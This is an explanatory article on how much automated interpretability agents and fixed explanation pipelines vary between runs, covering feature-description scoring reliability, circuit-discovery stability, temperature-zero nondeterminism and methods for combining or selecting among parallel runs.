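# How much interpretability agents vary between runs, and what combining parallel runs achieves

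## Fixed pipelines, agent loops and the sources of variation between runs

Interpretability research tries to explain which internal parts of a neural network respond to what, and how they produce its output. An investigation usually ends in a few sentences of plain English, which may describe a feature (a pattern of internal activity that stands for some concept), the role of one component in a task, or a behaviour that does not show in ordinary use. To test methods for finding hidden behaviours, researchers train models, called model organisms, to have a known hidden property, so that they can check a method's answer against it.

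Language models now do much of the work in interpretability, and some act as agents that also plan the experiments. An agent that investigates the same target (a model or part of a model) twice can produce two different descriptions of it. A run is one complete investigation, from the starting prompt to the final answer. Run-to-run variance is the spread in outcomes when an agent repeats an investigation with nothing deliberately changed. An obvious response is to run the agent many times and combine the results. Whether this makes the findings more reliable depends on where the differences come from and which errors all the runs share.

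Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the next word. Human researchers traced this ability to a circuit, a set of components that do the task together. The circuit contains 18 attention heads, which are components that, at each position in a text, fetch information from earlier positions. In the researchers' final description, head 9.9, which is in layer 9, is a "name mover" that copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence.

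People and agents reach such descriptions with much the same tools:

- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few feature directions, many of which people can put a name to.
- The logit lens turns the model's state at an intermediate layer into next-word probabilities, as if the remaining layers did not exist.
- Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another prompt and measures how the prediction changes.
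- A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour one way.

### Pipeline and loop

In a fixed pipeline, people set the steps in advance and a language model carries out some of them. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes a typical one for models that handle images and text. For each feature, the software selects up to five of the samples that activate it most strongly and gives them to a language model in one call, to complete the phrase "this neuron activates for". In a second prompt, the language model receives held-out samples that activate the feature, mixed with random samples as negatives, and picks the ones that fit the description. Its answers yield an F1 score, which falls when the description misses samples that activate the feature or fits random ones.

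Bills, Cammarata and colleagues popularised the approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and score it by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. According to *NeuronScope* (2026), most methods for explaining neurons still work in a single pass and produce one static description, without checking it against more of the neuron's behaviour.

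In an agent loop, the language model chooses each experiment after seeing the result of the previous one. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that forms hypotheses about parts of image models, tests them on real and synthetic images, and revises them until it can answer the question it was given.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent agent, which they built on Claude Opus 4.1. It investigates model components, including head 9.9, in a loop, starting with attention patterns and logit-lens readings for ten sentences. In each round, the agent reads the latest results, writes several hypotheses and specifies the next experiments, which outside software runs. It stops when it writes a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. It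 averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

In the first readings, head 9.9 put more than 80 percent of its attention on the person who was not giving anything. The agent proposed five explanations, from a general mechanism for retrieving "the other person" to a crude rule about word positions. To distinguish between them, it wrote new sentences with people talking instead of giving, names in swapped order, or three people instead of two. It concluded that the head promotes human names as recipients and does not respond to companies or celestial bodies, a narrower description than the published one.

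Haklay and colleagues also built a one-shot baseline, in which the same language model received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote its description in a single pass. It described head 9.9 as copying the "non-acting entity" in scenes of giving, with no restriction to humans. The model had almost no way to detect such a restriction, because all its evidence came from the task's own sentences, which are about people.

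A procedure can have features of both designs. In announcing the GPT-2 work under the same title, OpenAI reported that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to its own explanation and then revised the explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. People fixed those steps in advance, so the procedure is a pipeline, but as in an agent loop, the evidence in its last step depends on what the model wrote earlier.

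The choice between a fixed pipeline and an agent depends mostly on cost. EleutherAI estimated that a pipeline using Llama 3.1 could explain 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for about 1,300 dollars. An agent costs far more per concept. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls the agent MAIA impractical for the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder, but affordable once a selection step reduces them to a handful. Repeating each agent investigation ten times increases its cost about tenfold.

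### Where the differences come from

The first source of variation is the agent's own text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Two runs with the same prompt will therefore usually differ within the first few sentences of reasoning.

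The target model can add randomness. If the agent investigates it by talking to it, the target samples its replies too, so the same question may get a revealing answer in one run and a bland one in the next. This matters much less in circuit analysis, where the tools measure activity and probabilities directly, without sampling a reply. Tools can add randomness too. MAIA tests hypotheses on pictures from an image generator, which sometimes adds or omits objects against instructions, and the one-shot baseline for head 9.9 used a random sample of comparison sentences.

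Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most likely token instead of drawing one at random, but runs can still differ. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Inside a language model, these differences shift the probabilities very slightly, which can change the most likely token when two are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that one run completes with "eggs" and another with "butter".

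The order of the additions changes largely because of other people's requests, since a server processes several requests together in a batch and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified this varying load as the main reason hosted models give different answers at temperature zero. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the developers of the SGLang inference engine, adopts this explanation. Fixing the random seed does not remove the variation, because the seed controls only how tokens are drawn, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. Removing it requires software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch.

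Such software exists, but it runs more slowly. Higher precision also helps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that token probabilities varied with the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size, and that 32-bit arithmetic brought this variation close to zero. People who use a model through an API usually cannot apply either remedy. The effect is large enough to matter for agents, since *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports clear differences between runs of coding agents at temperature zero.

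Scores can also vary because of the judge, a language model that scores whether a run's answer matches the known truth. Haklay and colleagues used GPT-5 to match each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published descriptions for the circuit. A judge also samples tokens, so it may accept a borderline description one time and reject it another. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the agent or the judge changed. Scoring the same answer several times shows how much of the variation comes from the judge.

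Some runs produce nothing to score. In the experiments for *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), MAIA returned no description for about 10 neurons in one vision model and about 20 in another, so the experimenters reran it on those neurons until it returned one. This was reasonable, but it means that the published results already combine runs.

### Why small differences grow in a loop

A language model conditions each new token on all the text before it. In an agent loop, that text includes the results of experiments the agent ran, so a different word early in a run can lead to a different experiment and so to different evidence.

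Bjarnason and colleagues observed this in a coding task where an agent had to add a method to a class called Paginator in the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the Django source code, and nothing in the wording predicted which would succeed. The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and fixed the problem.

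Investigations of models leave at least as much room for this, because each round has several points where runs can diverge. For example, if the agent studying head 9.9 had not thought to try companies in place of people, it would have had no reason to limit its description to human names.

A fixed pipeline collects the same evidence whatever the model writes, provided that the software selects the same samples each time. The wording of the descriptions can still vary, and the score with it, so a pipeline is not automatically stable. In an agent loop, a small difference in what the model writes can also change what it investigates next, and so the rest of the run. This divergence is the main attraction of loops for anyone who wants to combine runs, because agents that follow different paths may find different things.

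### Repeatable and correct

When people ask whether an agent's results repeat, they may mean whether its runs reach the same conclusion, take the same path to it, or get the same score. Runs can match on one of these and differ on another.

Whether two runs reach the same conclusion depends on how finely one compares them. The one-shot description of head 9.9 and the agent's narrower one both fit the published "name mover" label reasonably well, but they disagree about what the head does with companies. Haklay and colleagues note that two researchers can reach the same conclusion through entirely different investigations. Such agreement should count for more than agreement between two near-copies of one investigation, because for the conclusion to be wrong, different experiments would all have to mislead in the same direction. An agent's score can also stay constant while its conclusions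 change, as when it explains nine of a circuit's 18 heads correctly in every run, but a different nine each time.

An agent can also pass all of these tests and be wrong. With a fixed seed and fully deterministic software, it will repeat a mistake word for word on every run.

Less artificial cases arise from what a model learned in training. Head 2.6 of the small language model Pythia-160M is labeled in the literature as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked this on 150 ordinary text examples and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of them. If an agent recalled the label and reported it in every run, its runs would agree completely, and a judge comparing them with the literature would give full marks each time. The agent that Haklay and colleagues actually used did not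 consistently find the previous-token pattern in its experiments, and the same judge would count that against it.

The imaginary agent is realistic. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the Mary-and-John circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. For another circuit, it said in every attempt that it did not know the published findings, but it still often guessed an account close to them. The agent also relied on experimental results, since its accuracy on the Mary-and-John circuit fell substantially when they scrambled most of those results. Still, runs can agree because of what the model had learned before its first experiment, in which case ten runs provide little more evidence than one.

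Habits and tools can have the same effect. Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples, and that its image editor sometimes failed to remove the object an experiment depended on. All of MAIA's runs share these habits and this editor. High scores offer limited protection against such errors. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations of GPT-2's neurons might only describe a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested those explanations more strictly and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates.

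### Combining runs

An aggregator is the rule, model or person that turns the results of several runs into one answer. Four kinds are in use:

- Choosing the best keeps the run that does best on some measure and discards the rest.
- Averaging takes the mean of the runs' scores or other numbers.
- Voting returns the answer that the most runs gave.
- Pooling findings passes what all the runs found to a further model or person, who writes one answer from it.

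Choosing and voting cannot return a correct answer that no run reached, although pooling sometimes can if several runs each find part of it. It is therefore useful to know the coverage, which is the chance that at least one of several runs reaches the correct answer, whether or not anyone can tell which one. If each run on a target succeeds independently with probability $p$, the coverage of $k$ runs is $1-(1-p)^k$. For example, if the single-run success rate, which is the fraction of runs on a target that succeed, is 20 percent, ten independent runs have a coverage of 89 percent.

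Evaluators usually have a fixed stock of recorded runs and estimate coverage from those. If $c$ of $m$ runs succeeded, the estimate that Bjarnason and colleagues use, under the name pass@k, is

$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible selections of $k$ runs that contain at least one success. With two successes in ten runs, the estimate for five runs is 78 percent.

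Averages over many targets need more care, because two agents with the same average success rate can benefit differently from repeated runs. For example, if one agent succeeds 20 percent of the time on every target, and another succeeds 40 percent of the time on half of the targets and never on the rest, their averages are equal. With ten runs per target, however, the first agent covers 89 percent of the targets and the second just under 50 percent, and further runs cannot raise the second agent's coverage above half. The facts it misses on the remaining targets are shared blind spots, meaning facts about a target that all or nearly all runs of a given agent miss, so that more runs do not help. A handful of failures is weak evidence of a shared blind spot, because an agent that succeeds in one run out of twenty will still fail ten times in a row about 60 percent of the time.

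## How repeatable fixed explanation pipelines are

A fixed pipeline ought to repeat more reliably than an agent, because people decide in advance which evidence it collects. But some of those decisions are arbitrary, and another team could reasonably choose different texts, different examples or a different language model to write the descriptions. If such choices change the results, a pipeline can give the same output every time and still be a poor guide to the target.

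### Scores for feature descriptions

For sparse-autoencoder features, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much the scores of automatic descriptions depend on such choices. They aimed for about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and the fifty times larger Apertus-8B. In the basic set-up, Google's Gemini Flash wrote a description of each feature from the ten texts that activate it most. Gemini Flash then scored the descriptions with four metrics:

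- Simulation: the scorer predicts from the description how strongly the feature responds to held-out text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- Detection: the scorer sorts ten texts that activate the feature and ten random ones by whether they fit the description. A score of 0.5 is chance.
- Fuzzing: the scorer sees texts with some words marked and judges whether the marked words match the description. Chance is again 0.5.
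- Purity: the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept. The score is high if the feature responds most strongly to the texts that express it.

They then changed one part of the pipeline at a time. They took the texts from four corpora (the Pile, on which both sets of autoencoders were trained, plus C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code). They drew five random samples of ten examples from the 100 most activating ones. They replaced Gemini Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the explainer, the model that writes the descriptions. Finally, they scored three paraphrases of each description on the same texts as the original.

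To express how well the scores held up, they used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between features and not from repeating the measurement:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose a pipeline scores three features on two draws each. Feature A gets 0.2 and 0.4, feature B gets 0.4 and 0.6, and feature C gets 0.6 and 0.8. The features' averages are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with a variance of 0.04. The two scores for each feature have a variance of 0.02. Averaging two scores halves the noise variance, so noise accounts for 0.01 of the 0.04 and real differences between features account for the other 0.03. The intraclass correlation is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.6.

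Now suppose A gets 0.1 and 0.5, B gets 0.7 and 0.3, and C gets 0.5 and 0.9. The averages are still 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but the variance within each feature is now 0.08. Half of that, 0.04, is enough to explain the whole spread of the averages, so the intraclass correlation is 0. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when the averages are closer together than expected from the noise.

By convention, values above 0.75 count as good, values from 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate and lower values as poor. The results were as follows:

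| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
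| | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

### What a value near zero means for one feature

The intraclass correlation is roughly the fraction of a feature's lead over the average feature that remains when the measurement is repeated. For example, if a feature on Pythia has a detection score of 0.70 and the average is about 0.62, then with an intraclass correlation of 0.18, the best guess for its score on a new draw is only 0.63. If the correlation is zero, the first score doesn't help predict the second, and a claim like "this feature has a clear description, with a simulation score of 0.7" applies only to the draw that was scored.

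Simulation scores can vary widely even when the explanation barely changes. In all five draws, Gemini Flash described feature 2208 on Pythia in nearly the same words, as algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. The detection score stayed at 0.65. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation in simulation scores to the texts used for scoring.

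A feature's description can also change between corpora while its score stays fairly stable. The pipeline described feature 63699 on Apertus as "headings, titles, or introductory sections" from the Pile and as assembly language from GitHub code, but the simulation scores across the four corpora only ranged from 0.68 to 0.82. Descriptions that differ this much can still get a high similarity score, since the standard measure of text similarity gave these four an average of 0.84 out of 1.

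Part of the instability in simulation scores affected all features at once, so the near-zero values for simulation need careful interpretation. On Pythia, the average simulation score over all features was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. If the random choices had been independent for each feature, the average over more than 200 features should have moved by only a few hundredths. The averages on Apertus followed almost the same sequence (0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13), which is very unlikely to be chance because the model and features were different. Something in the set-up of each draw, such as a random seed that picked examples at the same ranks for every feature, probably affected both models in the same way.

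Such a shift lowers the intraclass correlation without changing how the features rank. Even after correcting for it, the published averages and standard deviations imply a value of only about 0.1 for Pythia. The rankings were also unstable. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another 0.82 times as often as chance would predict. Calling these rankings "less consistent than chance" is an overstatement, since the confidence intervals for both the overlap and the intraclass correlation on Pythia include chance.

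Average detection scores barely changed between draws, but the features' scores were close together, with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06. Each score is based on 20 yes-or-no judgments, so changing one judgment moves it by 0.05. Much of the low intraclass correlation may therefore come from using too few judgments to distinguish similar features. This matters more for picking the best-described features than for measuring how well the pipeline does on average.

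### Explainers, wording and corpora

Changing the explainer reduced reliability less than redrawing the examples did, at least for simulation and detection. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash received the same ten texts, so this comparison isolates the effect of changing the model. Even with a value of 0.75 for detection on Pythia, the two explainers' top-ten lists had only one feature in common. For fuzzing, the interval around 0.30 runs from −0.13 to 0.65, too wide to tell whether the metric is unreliable or moderately reliable.

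The paraphrase test is the study's closest measure of the judge's own noise. If Gemini Flash scored at random, the four versions of a description would get unrelated scores on the same texts. The values on Pythia, 0.86 for simulation and 0.82 for detection, rule this out for those two metrics. For fuzzing, van der Ben and colleagues conclude from the low value that the metric is sensitive to surface wording. But they did not score the same wording repeatedly, so the low value may instead reflect noise in the scorer. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, which could have made its scores look more stable. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the values for simulation and detection stayed near 0.8 or higher, but purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

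Low reliability when the corpus changes is not necessarily a fault, because a feature that responds to program code may correctly score well on GitHub and poorly on Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

Van der Ben and colleagues compared three autoencoder designs and found that the design accounted for less of the variation in scores than the four pipeline choices combined, on every metric and both models. This matters because researchers often use these scores to argue that one design yields more interpretable features than another. In the detailed breakdown for simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50 percent of the variation, the corpus for 38 percent and the design for 2 percent. The figure for the draw includes the shift common to all features, so it probably overstates the effect of choosing different examples.

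Averaging several draws would make some of these scores usable. If one draw has an intraclass correlation of $\rho$ and the errors are independent, the average of $k$ draws has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

For fuzzing on Pythia, averaging five draws would raise the figure from 0.35 to 0.73. For detection, five draws would raise it from 0.18 to 0.52, and reaching 0.75 would take about 14. If $\rho$ is zero, no number of draws helps. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the draws share, such as when an explainer misreads a feature the same way every time.

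### Circuits as statistical estimates

Automatic circuit discovery software scores every edge (a connection between two components) by its effect on the target's answer and keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. Because this doesn't depend on a language model's prose, one might expect it to be more repeatable than a written description, which Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

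The score of an edge $e$ comes from activation patching on that edge alone. If $Y$ is the model's preference for the right answer and $M_e(x)$ is the edge's signal on a sentence $x$, the score is the change in $Y$ when the signal from an altered sentence $x'$ takes its place:

$$S(e,x,x')=Y(x,M_e(x'))-Y(x,M_e(x)).$$

This effect has an exact value for a given pair of sentences, but the value changes with the sentence and the alteration. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across sentences was often close to half its mean. When they used edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast approximation that estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

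A circuit is supposed to describe the whole task, so the software averages each edge's effect over a set of sentences. This makes the circuit a statistical estimate. If an edge's effect has a standard deviation equal to its mean, averaging over 100 independent sentences reduces the standard error to 10 percent of the mean. That is enough to distinguish an important edge from a negligible one, but not to rank two edges with similar effects reliably.

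Selecting which edges to keep turns these small errors into visible differences. If the software keeps the top 20 edges and the scores of the 20th and 21st differ by 2 percent, using a new set of sentences will often swap them. Some procedures also delete edges that no longer connect to the rest of the circuit, so losing one edge can remove others.

To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets by drawing sentences at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole procedure on each. They used EAP-IG, a more accurate version of EAP that averages the gradient over several steps between the two sentences. They measured the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Besides the Mary-and-John task, they tested subject-verb agreement and a task where the model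 has to name a year later than one in the prompt. The average overlaps were:

| Model | Later year | Mary and John | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The average index is 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 72 percent of their edges. For GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, the standard settings gave a circuit of 20 edges, so an index of 0.67 means about 16 shared edges. The perfect score for subject-verb agreement is less impressive because that circuit had only one edge.

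The lowest values partly reflect circuits that did not work, and such circuits can be expected to change with the data. On the Mary-and-John task, the resampled circuits for the two Llama models gave a different answer from the full model on about two-thirds of the inputs, compared with 11 percent for GPT-2 small. When the test used newly generated sentences instead, the average overlap was 0.79, and the share of different answers for Llama-3.2-1B on this task fell from 66 to 15 percent. A drop this large suggests that the two tests differed in more than how they chose sentences, so 0.56 should not be taken as the typical repeatability of EAP-IG.

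Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and tried seven combinations of estimator, averaging rule and type of patching for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the later-year task. Six of the circuits had almost the same error, 19 or 20 percent. One of the six was the median circuit of the whole set, and the other five overlapped with it by between 0.09 and 0.57. Choosing the circuit with the lowest error would therefore not settle which edges matter, because very different circuits reproduce the model about equally well.

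The plain-language summary of *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* warns that two researchers with the same model and task "could easily reach completely different conclusions". This warning fits the comparison of settings better than the resampling results, because even the least stable circuits kept about half of their edges under resampling. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so it can be low even when the important edges are stable and only minor ones change.

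### What a better method can remove

Some of this instability comes from the estimator and some from the target. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish three kinds of variance, only one of which clearly shrinks with a better method.

Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes when it is found using a new sample of the same kind of sentences. Wu and colleagues trace part of it to how EAP-IG weights its gradients. EAP-IG moves from the altered sentence to the original in equal steps, averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies the average by the total change in the edge's activity. But the activity may change much more in one step than in another. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in activity at that step.

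Suppose an edge's activity stays at 0 in the first of two steps and rises to 1 in the second, and the gradients are 4 and 1. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 1 × (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, mostly because of the gradient from the first step, when the edge's activity didn't change. CEAP gives it 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is the sum of several branches, CEAP always ranks them by how much patching each one would change the result, which EAP-IG does not always do.

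They compared the two methods on four GPT-2 and Pythia models. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 sentences from about 10,000 and measured the overlap between the four resulting circuits. CEAP's overlap was "higher than, or at least on par with" that of EAP-IG, and its circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about as well. The abstract calls the reduction substantial, but "on par" means little or no gain in some cases. Better weighting also cannot remove the variation that Méloux and colleagues found in the exact effects.

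Rephrasing variance is how much a circuit changes when the same task is worded differently. Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb sentences built from several templates. The circuits fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also differed between templates on the other tasks and in Pythia-160M. Méloux and colleagues had found a high overlap of 0.80 under paraphrasing, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and averaging can cancel out such differences.

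This limits what averaging can achieve. If a model handles two phrasings by two separate routes, averaging over enough sentences will give a very stable result, but that result will describe a mixture that the model may never use for any single sentence. It is unclear how general this problem is. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls finding one comprehensive circuit for a task "impossible". The full paper calls it "infeasible" in the introduction, but says only that it "may be challenging" in the abstract. The evidence comes from three simple tasks and supports the most cautious of these wordings.

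Sample-wise variance concerns the circuit's score and not the circuit. Wu and colleagues measure how badly a circuit reproduces the model by

$$U=\left|1-\frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|,$$

where $Q$ is the change in the answer when the altered sentence is replaced by the original. If the model's change is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.46, $U$ is 0.08. If they are 0.01 and 0.05, the gap is the same but $U$ is 4. A circuit can therefore get terrible scores on sentences to which the model itself barely reacts, which is why Wu and colleagues consider this variance mostly harmless.

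### What fixing the steps buys

Circuit discovery gives the same result each time it is run with the same sentences, settings and random seeds, apart from rounding differences that hardware and software can introduce. Description pipelines are nearly as repeatable if their users save the texts, prompts and model version, although a hosted language model may still vary its wording. Rerunning a pipeline lets other people check a published result and find mistakes in the code, but it provides no new evidence about the target because every run uses the same sentences.

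The larger benefit of a fixed pipeline is that researchers can change one step and hold the rest constant. This let van der Ben and colleagues separate the effect of the explainer from that of the examples, and let Wu and colleagues compare two scoring rules on the same sentences. In an agent loop, changing the language model also changes the experiments, so researchers can't easily tell whether a different conclusion comes from the new evidence or from a new interpretation of it.

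The result of a fixed pipeline still depends on the choices behind its steps. If a pipeline always uses the same ten examples, its users never see how much the result would vary with a different ten. Both groups that measured this variation recommend reporting it. van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring on several random draws and treating an intraclass correlation below 0.5 as a warning. Méloux and colleagues suggest resampling the data and publishing the average overlap between circuits. The extra computation is modest. The five-draw test on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours.

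An agent chooses its own examples in each run, which adds to its run-to-run variance much as redrawing a pipeline's examples would. A frozen pipeline keeps its examples fixed, so a fair comparison with an agent needs to vary the pipeline's inputs too. This applies both to the one-shot baseline that Haklay and colleagues compared with their agent and to the single-prompt tool tests in AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours.

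## A circuit-analysis agent run several times, and choosing the best run

Haklay and colleagues ran both their agent and their one-shot baseline several times on the same circuits, so their results show how much each system varies. They also propose using this variation by scoring every run without looking at the published answer and keeping the best one.

### Fifteen groupings per circuit

The experiment covered six circuits that human researchers had already explained. Two perform the Mary-and-John task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four name a later year, complete acronyms, recall the color of an object from a list, and track which object is in which box. The acronym circuit has eight attention heads and the box circuit has about 60. Both systems started from the published list of each circuit's components, so the results don't reflect the instability of circuit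 discovery that Wu and colleagues measured.

Each system first described every component separately. A language model then read all the descriptions for a circuit and grouped the components by function. Haklay and colleagues produced three full sets of descriptions for each circuit and had the model repeat the grouping five times per set, which gave 15 groupings per circuit. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total.

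The agent matched the published descriptions and groups about as well as the one-shot baseline did, so designing its own experiments did not improve its agreement with the literature. The experiments may still have been useful, because a comparison with the literature cannot measure the value of a finding that goes beyond it, such as the agent's claim that head 9.9 ignores companies.

### Scoring a grouping without the published answer

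The score that Haklay and colleagues propose rests on a swap test. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they first exchanged the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and then, separately, the weights that determine what it passes on from there (OV). After each exchange, they measured how far the model's next-word probabilities had moved, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero if nothing changed. The distance between two heads is the average of the two effects over 40 sentences from the task:

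$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

In GPT-2 small, for example, the name mover head 10.0 is closer to the other name movers than to heads from other groups.

The silhouette score turns these distances into a grade for a whole grouping. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is

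$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. If a head has an average distance of 0.1 to its own group and 0.2 to the nearest other group, it scores 0.5. If the model had put it in that other group instead, it would score −0.5.

Haklay and colleagues compared the two systems' groupings with the published ones and with random groupings that had the same group sizes. The scores were as follows, with the spread after each average:

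| Circuit | Random | Published | Agent, average | Agent, best | One-shot, average | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 ± 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.08 ± 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 ± 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 ± 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 ± 0.13 | 0.16 | −0.02 ± 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.00 ± 0.10 | 0.30 |
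| Colored objects | −0.28 ± 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.17 | −0.13 ± 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.09 ± 0.02 | −0.08 |

The later-year circuit is missing, probably because the swap test covers only attention heads, and all eight heads in that circuit have the same published role.

Both systems did better than random on every circuit, but on most circuits their average scores were well below the published grouping's. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the agent's scores averaged 0.03 with a spread of 0.09, so you can't tell much from a single run about how well the agent usually does.

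The one-shot baseline varied almost as much. Its spread was larger than the agent's on one circuit, smaller on three and the same on one. The baseline cannot choose its own experiments, so the agent's experiment loop is not the only cause of the variation. Two steps that both systems share, wording the descriptions and sorting, can also change a grouping.

Sorting each of the three sets of descriptions five times could separate these causes. If five sortings of the same descriptions differ as much as sortings of different descriptions, the variation comes from the sorting, and repeating the expensive investigations adds little. The published averages and spreads combine both sources of variation.

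### Does the most coherent run agree best with the experts?

Choosing the run with the highest silhouette score helps only if that score tracks correctness. Haklay and colleagues checked this with Kendall's rank correlation between the silhouette score and agreement with the published groups. Across all pairs of groupings, the correlation is 1 if the one with the higher silhouette score always agrees better with the published groups, −1 if it always agrees worse, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a correlation of $\tau$ means the two measures rank a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs the same way.

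The last column below shows the estimated gain in agreement with the experts, in standard deviations, from picking the most coherent of 15 independent groupings. This assumes that coherence and agreement are both roughly normally distributed.

| Circuit | Kendall correlation | Pairs ranked the same way | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.739 | 87% | 1.6 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | 0.034 | 52% | 0.1 |
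| Acronyms | 0.506 | 75% | 1.2 |
| Colored objects | 0.318 | 66% | 0.8 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.378 | 69% | 1.0 |

Choosing the most coherent grouping would work well on GPT-2 small, but on Pythia-160M it would do hardly better than picking one at random, even though the task is the same. This is a serious problem for the method because calculating the correlation requires the published answer. A researcher with a new circuit would not have that answer, and so could not tell whether choosing by coherence would work.

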